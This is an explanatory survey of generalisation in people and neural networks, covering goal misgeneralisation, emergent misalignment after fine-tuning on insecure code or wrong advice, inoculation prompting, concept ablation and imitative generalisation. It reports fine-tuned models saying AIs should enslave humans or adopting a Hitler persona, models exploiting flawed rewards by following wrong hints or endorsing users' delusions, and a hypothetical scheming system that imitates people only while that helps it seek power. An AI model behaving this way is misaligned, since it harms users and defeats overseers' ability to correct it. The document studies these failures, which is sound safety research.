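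The new test helps separate the effects of architecture and training. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training. Methods that distorted textures, mixed images together or rewarded shape answers all increased the preference for shape. They then kept the training method the same and varied the architecture. Swin and CMT, two transformers designed to combine details from neighbouring parts of an image, recognised shapes better than the plain vision transformer. Both architecture and training therefore affect which clue a network favours.

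Other recent work has changed the training in ways that resemble human experience.

- *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) trained networks on line drawings before colour photographs, which shifted their decisions towards shape in the seven categories tested.
- *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared networks trained with and without images that imitate the development of human vision, using three collections of photographs.
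- *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture when the cues conflict, and that adding guidance from language to their training moved them clearly towards shape.

Results for larger models are less consistent. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion images with captions, and three of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images. On the original test, all three DINOv2 models but only one OpenCLIP model had a statistically significant preference for shape. On the new test, all six did. Texture bias is therefore not inherent to neural networks, though it remains common in those trained only to label photographs. All these results are for models that process images and may not carry over to current assistants that handle text and images together.

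### The same order, but few tasks

The strongest similarity is that people and small networks both start with common answers or one-feature rules and learn exceptions later. But all three studies that found this came from one research group led from Oxford, and two of them used categories of three features. The order of learning also need not determine the final rule, in either people or networks.

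People and networks differ more in which clue or explanation they favour when several are available, but the results depend on how researchers trained the networks and measured the preference. After training on the right examples, networks stopped penalising flexible shapes and relied less on texture. We know much less about how far people's preferences would shift, because none of these studies retrained people for nearly as long.

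None of the category experiments tested both people and networks on an input whose category the training examples don't determine, such as 110 in the three-feature example. The hidden-feature test with the bees came closest, but only people took it.

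## Which rule does an AI system learn when several fit its training?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it receives is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

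Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It followed colour rather than shape, much as image networks often rely on the simplest feature that works.

Such cases are called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable but pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one in the language model Gopher. The researchers gave Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each missing value and then answered. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "ask something before answering".

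The game agents had learned only from their training levels. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). That earlier learning might make it generalise more like people do.

### Insecure code and broad harm

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on about 6,000 programming tasks. In every example the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. At least three rules fit this data:

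- write insecure code
- behave maliciously in every conversation
- behave maliciously in conversations that look like programming

The model learned to do more than write bad code. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in the tests, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, which reports the figures from the study's publication in *Nature*. For a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was 50%. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that when a researcher asked one of the fine-tuned models for three philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

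*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help to explain it. In the first, models trained on secure code for the same tasks did not become broadly misaligned. In the second, models were trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests either. The assistant's code was identical in the harmful and educational versions, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that malice was a natural explanation of the assistant's behaviour in the harmful version but not in the educational one.

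They found the effect by chance and were surprised by it. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they surveyed AI safety researchers before publication on how surprising the results were. Surprise is a rough measure of the gap between the rule people expect a model to learn and the one it does learn.

The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than blatant ones.

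The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers construct the examples, and more realistic data produced weaker results. When Wang and colleagues trained models on natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also warns that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data.

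### Why the general rule can be easier

A model trained to give bad medical advice can become malicious in general, even though giving bad medical advice and nothing else would also fit its training. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, compares the two solutions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency relates a solution's training loss to the size of the change in the weights, and stability is how well the solution withstands disturbance.

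A model with two weights shows how a general solution can be more efficient than a narrow one. Suppose the model's harmfulness is 2g + m on medical questions and 2g on all others. The weight g controls harm on every question, and m adds harm only on medical ones. The factor of 2 reflects an assumption that pretraining has already given the model a strong internal distinction between harmful and harmless answers. Both weights start at zero. The training examples are all medical and require 2g + m = 1.

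| Solution | g | m | Harm on medical questions | Harm on other questions | Squared size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Found by gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

All three solutions fit perfectly, but the narrow one needs a much larger change. Gradient descent finds the smallest change, which spreads most of the harm to questions outside the training. If the factor were one half instead of 2, the harm on other questions would fall to 0.2. In this model, the spread of harm depends on what the network could already represent easily.

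The comparison by Turner, Soligo and colleagues is unusually direct evidence about what is simple for a network. The researchers took two solutions to the same task in the same network and measured properties that affect training, rather than scoring functions with a formula or a compression program. A small change in the weights corresponds to gradient descent's tendency toward least-norm solutions, and stability resembles a low learning coefficient. Many people would rank the rules differently by their English descriptions, and would probably find "give bad medical advice" at least as natural a summary of the examples as "be harmful".

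Wang and colleagues found a different kind of support when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The models still became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and so carries far less information than a written example. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

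Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the preference by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they trained a model on risky financial advice. None of these variations produced a model that fitted the training data just as well and was meaningfully better aligned on other questions. They tested this on only one model and one dataset, but the result suggests that small adjustments to training won't make the narrow rule the default.

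### From facts to a persona

In work on "weird generalisation" from December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that the model normally still identified as ChatGPT, but in the unusual format it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of general questions.

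Description length offers a plausible explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 90 answers takes 3 bits more to state than the answer the model would otherwise predict. Learning them separately would take 270 bits. If "answer as Hitler would" takes 20 bits, because the model was trained on so much text about him, the persona is a much simpler hypothesis. A network trained on no history would lack this short description. The argument fits the proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure simplicity relative to what a learner already knows.

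Wang and colleagues looked for something like a persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment.

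A persona does not explain everything that changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) induced misalignment in four models at rates of 17% to 35%, and found that most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations. Features for refusing requests and responding to crises weakened.

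Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. They recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A result that surprised people was therefore fairly predictable from the original model's internal activity. However, the −0.73 figure overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation.

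They also rewrote the training data in another format while keeping its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code or insecure code into advice. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The model's generalisation therefore depended on format, which people would mostly ignore when the content is the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not acquire a general evil persona. When the researchers told unmodified models to act evil, rather than fine-tuning them, the harm did not fade consistently with distance from the training data. But in one of the four models it faded about as strongly as it did after fine-tuning, which makes the contrast less clear. The two accounts can also be combined. Dubiński and colleagues propose that models learn "conditional personas", which appear in some contexts and not in others. This fits the Hitler experiment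 well, and a persona tied to contexts that resemble the training data would also fade with distance.

### Inoculation prompting

If training favours the rule that needs the least change, developers might get a different rule by changing what the model still has to learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this by training the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

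In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish with normal capitalization.

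Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, the Spanish examples leave little error for training to correct. In the two-weight model, suppose a prompt raises harmfulness from 0 to 0.9 before training. Training then has to raise it by only 0.1 instead of 1, and harmfulness on other questions asked without the prompt ends at 0.08 instead of 0.8.

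Several of their experiments support this explanation. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. A prompt that described code with subtle errors also did so, but a similar one that mentioned code without errors did not help. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards.

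The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, even without the prompt. This is useful if developers want to teach that narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest the behaviour persisted because their prompt targeted malice in general. The two-weight model doesn't capture this, because in that model a smaller update also weakens the narrow habit.

The main failure is that the model can learn to keep the trait for certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training prompt restored, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models that had not been inoculated. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some models, and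 so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Other remedies fail in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues asked models general questions, first without and then with a cue from the training data, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
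| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code for educational purposes | near zero | 7.1% |

After harmless chats are mixed in, the rule "behave maliciously in every conversation" no longer fits the training data, but "behave maliciously in conversations that look like programming" still does. The models seem to have learned something close to the second rule, although "write insecure code" fits just as well. The remedies still helped, especially the 10,000 harmless chats, but the remaining problem would not have been visible in a test without the cue. The educational result also qualifies the original control experiment, since a legitimate purpose did not fully protect GPT-4.1.

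Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used inoculation prompting when training its own systems by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the false answers came from another model. Slightly different prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. The experiment used fixed examples rather than rewards, so it only approximates what Anthropic does.

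Newer variants try to make the condition narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a stratified form of the method. On prompts that did not ask for the trait, leakage was lower than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and clearly lower in 33. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses adapters, small sets of added weights, and reports fewer surprising triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculates at an earlier stage of training and ties the inoculation to an invented word. Every cue containing that word still raised misalignment, and telling the model that the word did not apply often failed to prevent this.

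### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the network's internal activity instead of its prompt. Researchers first look for a direction in that activity that represents an unwanted concept. If h is the list of numbers that describes the activity at some layer, and v is a direction of length 1, they replace h with

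h − (h · v)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. They do this throughout fine-tuning, so the network can't reduce its loss by relying on the concept. Afterwards they stop removing it and use the model normally.

In the two-weight model, ablation disconnects g, the general tendency, during training. Changing g then has no effect on the loss, so g stays at zero. Training has to take the longer route of raising m to 1, and the model learns the narrow rule. Inoculation, by contrast, keeps the general tendency available but reduces how much of the training data it has to account for.

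The method depends on choosing the right direction. A network may represent a concept along several directions, so removing one can leave the others available. Li and colleagues found that removing a misalignment direction taken from one model can make another model more misaligned, although they removed directions after training rather than during it. They tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing a misalignment direction found in that same model cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

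Researchers also have to recognise the unwanted concept before they can remove it. This is easier when the concept is malice than when two innocent-looking rules differ only on questions that nobody can check. The instrumental policy of saying what a judge would accept may use the same model of people that an honest assistant needs to be helpful, so removing the concept could also damage the assistant's helpfulness. Inoculation also requires researchers to recognise the unwanted trait, because they have to describe it in the prompt.

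### Has pretraining made models more human?

Models have clearly learned many human concepts from human text, and fine-tuning makes use of them. The result of the educational control experiment depended on the user's purpose, a distinction that matters to people and is hard to find in the code itself. Someone who read the 90 biographical answers might well guess Hitler too. Rules based on such concepts would be extremely long for a network without pretraining. Marty and colleagues predicted that pretraining would make complex features easier to learn, and malice and personal identity look like good examples.

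Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs that a model's earlier learning shapes the outcome. The model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more from tasks a model had already learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. This supports the idea that new behaviour spreads along distinctions the model already has.

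*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Some erosion seems likely, because features for refusal weaken, and Zhang and colleagues found that even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some misalignment. But Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

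A model can share people's concepts but give them different weight. Li and colleagues added random tokens, or fragments of text, to the end of eight questions and found that the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. A person would treat those as the same question with a typing error. The prompts that revived the Hitler persona by forbidding it are another example of this difference. Tan and colleagues found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some broad misalignment, though few people would take that fondness as a sign of malice.

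Pretraining has probably made models more like people in which hypotheses they can express briefly, but much less so in how they choose among them. The evidence about how they choose is indirect, because none of these experiments showed people the same training examples and asked what their author would do next. Such a test would be cheap, and it would help explain why people fail to foresee emergent misalignment. They may infer a different rule from the examples, or they may infer the same malicious author but not expect a model to act like that author.

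## Can human judgement replace the network's prior?

Pretraining may give a network many human concepts without making it choose among hypotheses as people would. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020), would leave that choice to people. Networks would still make most of the individual judgements, but only on the kinds of input they had seen in training.

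Christiano builds the proposal up from easier cases. Let D be the labelled training data and D* the new inputs. D might contain forecasts from the last few years, and D* might contain questions about the coming years. If both are small, a person can study D and then answer everything in D*. If only D* is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn from their answers and answer the rest. In the hard case, D is also large, perhaps billions of examples, and nobody can study it. People then need a text that describes what they would have learned from D.

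### The procedure

Call this background text Z. It might be a few pages of assumptions, methods for extrapolating trends and rough estimates. The best Z is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every example in D, with input x and label y. Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the text before seeing D. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give the label y if they took the text as true. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes how to find such a text and use it:

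1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and how plausible various labels are if a given text is true. Two networks learn to predict these judgements. Since people are bad at stating exact probabilities, they compare pairs of texts or labels instead.
2. A search looks for the Z with the highest total, using the two networks' predictions.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well, and the two networks learn from the new judgements.
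4. People read the best Z and use it to label a random sample of D*.
5. A final network learns from those labels alone and then labels the rest of D*.

The final network never has to generalise out of distribution, because its training examples are a random sample of the inputs it will label. People make the step from D to D* when they apply Z to the new inputs. The repeated judging in step 3 is meant to keep the two judging networks from having to generalise out of distribution as well.

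If we take logarithms to base 2 and reverse the sign, the objective is the description length of the labels, with Z as the hypothesis. Using human judgement changes the language in which we measure this length. Christiano likens the human judge to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to the program.

Christiano also wants Z to express uncertainty, for example by saying that each person with a disease infects between two and three others. But Becker-Kahn (2022) points out in *Notes on Learning the Prior* that the objective seems to pick a single best Z, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would average over every possible Z. A rival text that is almost as good would then not affect the answers unless Z happened to mention it.

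### The husky on grass

Suppose people give the text "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a prior of 2^-20, and the text "a picture shows a husky if there is snow below" a prior of 2^-35. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If every husky in D is easy to recognise and stands on snow, the two texts fit the labels equally well. The first text therefore remains favoured by 15 bits, or about 33,000 to 1, however many such photographs there are.

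Other photographs may favour the snow text. If a husky is half hidden or faces away from the camera, someone using the wolf-like text may be only 50% sure of the label, while someone using the snow text is certain. Each such photograph favours the snow text by one bit, so ten of them reduce the wolf-like text's lead to 5 bits and twenty put the snow text 5 bits ahead.

The search might still find a third text that adds notes on how huskies look from behind or when partly hidden. If the notes take 8 bits and remove all doubt about the unclear photographs, the total scores are as follows.

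| Text | No unclear photographs | 10 unclear photographs | 20 unclear photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | −20 | −30 | −40 |
| Snow below | −35 | −35 | −35 |
| Wolf-like dog, with notes | −28 | −28 | −28 |

The human prior initially favours sensible rules, but enough data can overcome it. Whether people end up with a sensible rule also depends on whether the search finds one that explains the awkward examples.

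If one of the wolf-like texts wins, people use it to label pictures from the new collection, including huskies on grass. The white-pixel rule doesn't fit those labels, so training the final network on them favors a different rule.

### Finding the text

Gradient descent can't search over texts because words don't change by small amounts, and trying every text is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 texts of 100 words. Christiano suggests that people could guide the search by proposing texts, or changes to the current text. A network could learn to imitate their proposals, and the search could then adjust the numbers inside that network, which can change by small amounts. He thinks this would plausibly be no harder than training an ordinary network, but he doesn't demonstrate it.

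A good search could also find a text that tells people to copy the output of a particular large neural network, an example Barnes gives in an interview with AXRP (2021). This hypothesis fits the training labels perfectly, but people who follow it are again relying on whatever rule the network learned. The human prior therefore has to assign it a low probability.

It is hard to say how large the penalty for copying the network should be. If copying fits the labels better than any readable text by a tenth of a bit per example, it gains 100,000 bits over a million examples, which would outweigh any modest penalty. Barnes would like a guarantee that, if people could understand any more of what the network knows, a text explaining that knowledge would score higher than the instruction to trust the network. She thinks this may be possible but finds it very confusing.

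### Knowledge that words cannot carry

Explaining how to recognise a dog breed is harder than showing someone a few examples. Diagrams would help, and people are unusually good at seeing, so other subjects would be much harder to explain. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs using only a text. The text would have to explain how to find edges from the values of individual pixels, and then how to identify ears and tails from those edges. Most people would be in a similar position with protein folding. A text containing everything learned by AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, would be extremely long, and its readers would have little idea what it meant.

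The basic scheme also limits performance to what people can do with the text. Christiano concedes that its forecasts would not even match those of a person who had spent years practising on D. A network trained directly on D might do much better on familiar inputs, so developers would have a reason to prefer it. This is a serious problem because the proposal is meant to keep AI systems competitive as well as safe.

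Christiano proposes letting Z grow into something like a library. Becker-Kahn compares this to letting a person consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question. Other AI systems could help people use Z. In debate, two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, citing short passages from Z. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to AI assistants trained to imitate people working with earlier assistants.

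Z could also supply knowledge that ordinary debates handle badly. Barnes mentions physics problems where one argument uses forces and another uses conservation of energy. Experience with thousands of problems may show which kind of argument is more reliable for a given question, but nobody can go through them all during a debate. If Z already contained the lesson, the debaters could cite it.

However, the assistants are networks too. If they learned to help people with D and then had to help with D*, the scheme would again depend on a network generalising out of distribution. Christiano replies that developers should train separate assistants for D and D*, or train the same ones on both. This removes the obvious shift from D to D*, but researchers would first have to solve another training problem.

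### Scoring a library that nobody can read

A person can label one photograph using only the part of Z that deals with similar dogs, but to score Prior(Z) they have to judge the whole library. Geoffrey Irving discussed this problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), and Becker-Kahn works through the argument.

Suppose Z consists of N statements. The prior is the probability that all of them are true,

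Prior(Z) = P(A1 and A2 and … and AN).

A single statement that is certainly false makes this zero. Even a library of very probable statements can get a low score. If 1,000 statements each have a 99% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. These scores differ by more than 14 bits, which is almost the wolf-like text's entire lead over the snow text. So to score Z, people need to know how its statements depend on one another, and they can think through those connections for only a few statements at a time.

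The task would be manageable if each statement depended on only a few others, since people could judge small groups and combine the results. Irving's example shows why this is unlikely. Many language models represent sentences as points in a smooth space, where a small step changes the sentence only slightly. One could start at a description of huskies and move gradually to "ripe tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring sentences along the way would have nearly the same meaning, even though the first and last are unrelated. Each statement would be closely tied to many others, with no clear boundary between those that matter to it and those that don't.

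Becker-Kahn notes that Bowman and colleagues produced paths of this kind with a real model, and that the results were messier. On one path, the sentence "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". If Z contained both, its prior would be zero. Attaching a probability to each statement might avoid a zero prior, but would make the scoring even harder.

Irving also considers a weaker assumption, that one can calculate the prior of the whole library from the probabilities of all groups of up to n statements. Becker-Kahn uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Consider these three statements about a roll:

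- it is 1 or 2
- it is 1 or 3
- it is 2 or 3

Any two of them are true together with probability one quarter, but all three can never be true together. If the last statement is instead "it is 1 or 4", the probability for every pair is still one quarter, but all three statements are true together whenever the roll is 1, so their joint probability is also one quarter. Someone who knows only the probabilities of single statements and pairs can't tell the two cases apart.

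A dishonest debater could exploit this to defend a contradictory Z using only correct claims about pairs of statements. Checking larger groups would not solve the problem, because similar examples exist for groups of any size. Shah thinks the scheme needs a way to block such arguments when the debater knows that the assumption fails. Irving wants to understand the failures well enough to know how large a safety margin to leave. Becker-Kahn sees a fairly clear mathematical project in classifying the patterns of dependence that make the assumption fail.

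In a reply to Becker-Kahn, Irving doubts that anyone can avoid simplifying assumptions altogether. If part of what a network knows is statistical, people will need a simplifying assumption to understand it. Either the errors from that assumption are smaller than the safety margin, or developers must find a way to make the system act only on knowledge that people can interpret. Both options look difficult, and researchers have not shown that either is possible.

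### From a text to an annotated network

Christiano originally imagined a Z much larger than any network, perhaps trillions of words long, with another network that could produce any word of it on request. About a year later, in a comment that Becker-Kahn quotes, he wrote that he had moved away from this idea and now expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network, the one that ordinary training on D would produce. That network's weights already contain a compressed version of the useful patterns in D. To compete with it, people need access to the same patterns, so Z may have to look a lot like the weights. Irving also considers this likely.

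Barnes describes a version in which Z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might label one unit as a detector of dog ears and the last unit as a detector of huskies. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and it can start from a network already trained on D. People can then leave some of the work to the network. The blind labeller no longer has to calculate edges from pixels, because the network can detect pointy ears, a fluffy coat and a tail.

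The likelihood and the prior catch different mistakes in the notes. If a note describes a unit as detecting pointy ears but the unit detects boats, people who rely on the note will mislabel dogs, which lowers the likelihood. If a note describes a unit as detecting huskies but the unit detects snow, people will still get every label in D right, so only the prior can catch the error. People should find it implausible that a husky detector depends on a snow detector and on nothing that responds to ears, tails or fur.

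The proposal now looks much like interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Barnes compares it to Microscope AI, interpretability researcher Chris Olah's idea that people could train a network, work out what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation would search directly for a network that people can understand, instead of training one and then trying to understand it. Both require a network's knowledge to be put in a form people can understand, and it is unclear whether this is possible for every network. There is some evidence that it can work for images. OpenAI's interpretability team built a collection of visualisations of image networks and, according to Barnes, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart.

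Judging a mechanism is harder than judging a sentence, though. The small network that learned to add by rotating around a circle gives correct answers by a method few people would think of. Someone who saw its annotated weights might well rate them less plausible than a simpler mechanism that was wrong. A human prior over mechanisms could therefore reject strange but sound knowledge along with the snow detectors, and the most useful knowledge in a superhuman network may well look strange.

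### What is left of the network's prior

A reader of *Learning the prior* asked whether the proposal only moves the problem, since a network still has to learn to predict what people would say. Christiano replied that people can label as many random inputs from D* as the network needs, and that networks are reliable under those conditions. His reply is mostly right, but it concerns average performance. Two networks with different architectures would still give slightly different answers after training on the same labels. Christiano also expects an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to images altered to cause mistakes.

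Rare failures are a more serious gap. Suppose a network gives a disastrous answer at random, on average once in 100,000 inputs. If it learns from 10,000 human labels and then labels another 100,000 inputs, there is about a 90% chance that no such answer appears on the training inputs, but a 63% chance that at least one appears in use. Christiano accepts this but regards it as a separate problem that people could at least work on. A good Z would let them check whether any particular answer was acceptable, which they might otherwise be unable to do, and so look for inputs that cause bad ones.

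The final network might also imitate people for the wrong reason. In a newsletter that Becker-Kahn quotes, Shah wrote that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't guarantee that it will. It could seek power and give human-like answers only while that helps it. Becker-Kahn knows of no strong argument that the scheme prevents this. The claim that training inputs and later inputs come from the same source is also idealised, because a capable system might infer the date or detect that its developers can no longer change it.

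Another reader applied this worry to the learned prior itself. If ordinary training can produce networks that contain scheming agents, the networks that predict human judgements might contain them too, and those agents could distort the scores the networks give to texts. Interpretability tools might reveal such an agent, but it would have a strong reason to look harmless. The proposal's main benefit is therefore limited to replacing the network's prior when generalising from old inputs to new ones. It still relies on training to produce honest imitators.

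### What researchers have tried

No published system seems to carry out all five steps. Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and told AXRP that "we really don't know" what a working version would look like. The closest experiments are in prompt optimisation, which improves a language model's answers by changing its instructions but not its weights.

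Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, use an objective of almost the same form. Given an answer a, they look for a question q that makes

log P(a | q) + log P(q)

large. Here P(q) is the probability that a language model gives to the question as a piece of text. They argue that leaving out this prior explains a known oddity of prompt optimisation, which is that the best prompts it finds are often strings of gibberish.

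Their method starts from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to read text backwards so that it could go from an answer to a question. The method then changes, adds or deletes a word or two at a time, and accepts each change with a probability that depends on how it affects the objective. They tested it on 371 pairs of questions and answers with a small version of Meta's language model Llama. A standard search without the prior found prompts that made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but these prompts were far from normal language. The new method's questions were the most fluent of those compared, and made the answers only slightly less probable than the real questions did.

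Two other search methods produced much less fluent prompts when they started from random text, even though one used a penalty meant to keep the text fluent. This supports Christiano's worry that searching over texts is hard, and that writing down a good objective is not enough. But fluency is a weak substitute for human judgement, because a claim that people would reject, such as "A husky is a dog that stands on snow", can still be fluent. The experiment also fitted each question to a single answer and did not test whether a text learned from one set of inputs helps with another.

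Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, asked whether an unwanted rule that would be hidden in a model's weights can be read in its instructions. They used GEPA, a method that runs a language model on many tasks, shows the answers and their rewards to a second model, and has that model write better instructions. GEPA repeats this process and keeps the instructions that earn the most reward.

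They built three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In another, the model got a higher reward for endorsing users' delusions, but only with users who trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model had to criticise its own word puzzles, and admitting a flaw could lower its score. When an instruction made the model exploit the reward often, the instruction usually stated the exploit in plain English. Models that learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning.

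Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. With those instructions gone, the model exploited the reward less often and generally did better by the standard the researchers really cared about. Something similar happens in imitative generalisation when people give a lower score to a text that mentions snow. In both cases the learned rule is written in words, so someone can object to it before the system uses it.

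On two of the three tasks, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Deleting the objectionable instructions sometimes left harmless-looking ones that still encouraged the unwanted behaviour. For instance, after the explicit instruction to endorse users' delusions was deleted, an instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse them.

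Instructions also need to mention only what the model would not do anyway. In an early version of the word puzzles, the model often left out the self-criticism even before any optimisation, so the instructions did not have to tell it to do so. The network's existing tendencies determine whatever the text does not specify. Imitative generalisation has people apply the text so that human habits determine those details instead. Neither experiment includes that step.

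| | Imitative generalisation | Nando Tezoh and colleagues | Biddulph and Carroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text has to account for | all the training labels | one answer | rewards on many tasks |
| What favours sensible texts | human judgements of plausibility | a language model's judgement of fluency | a language model writes the drafts |
| Who applies the text | people, then a network that imitates them | a language model | a language model |

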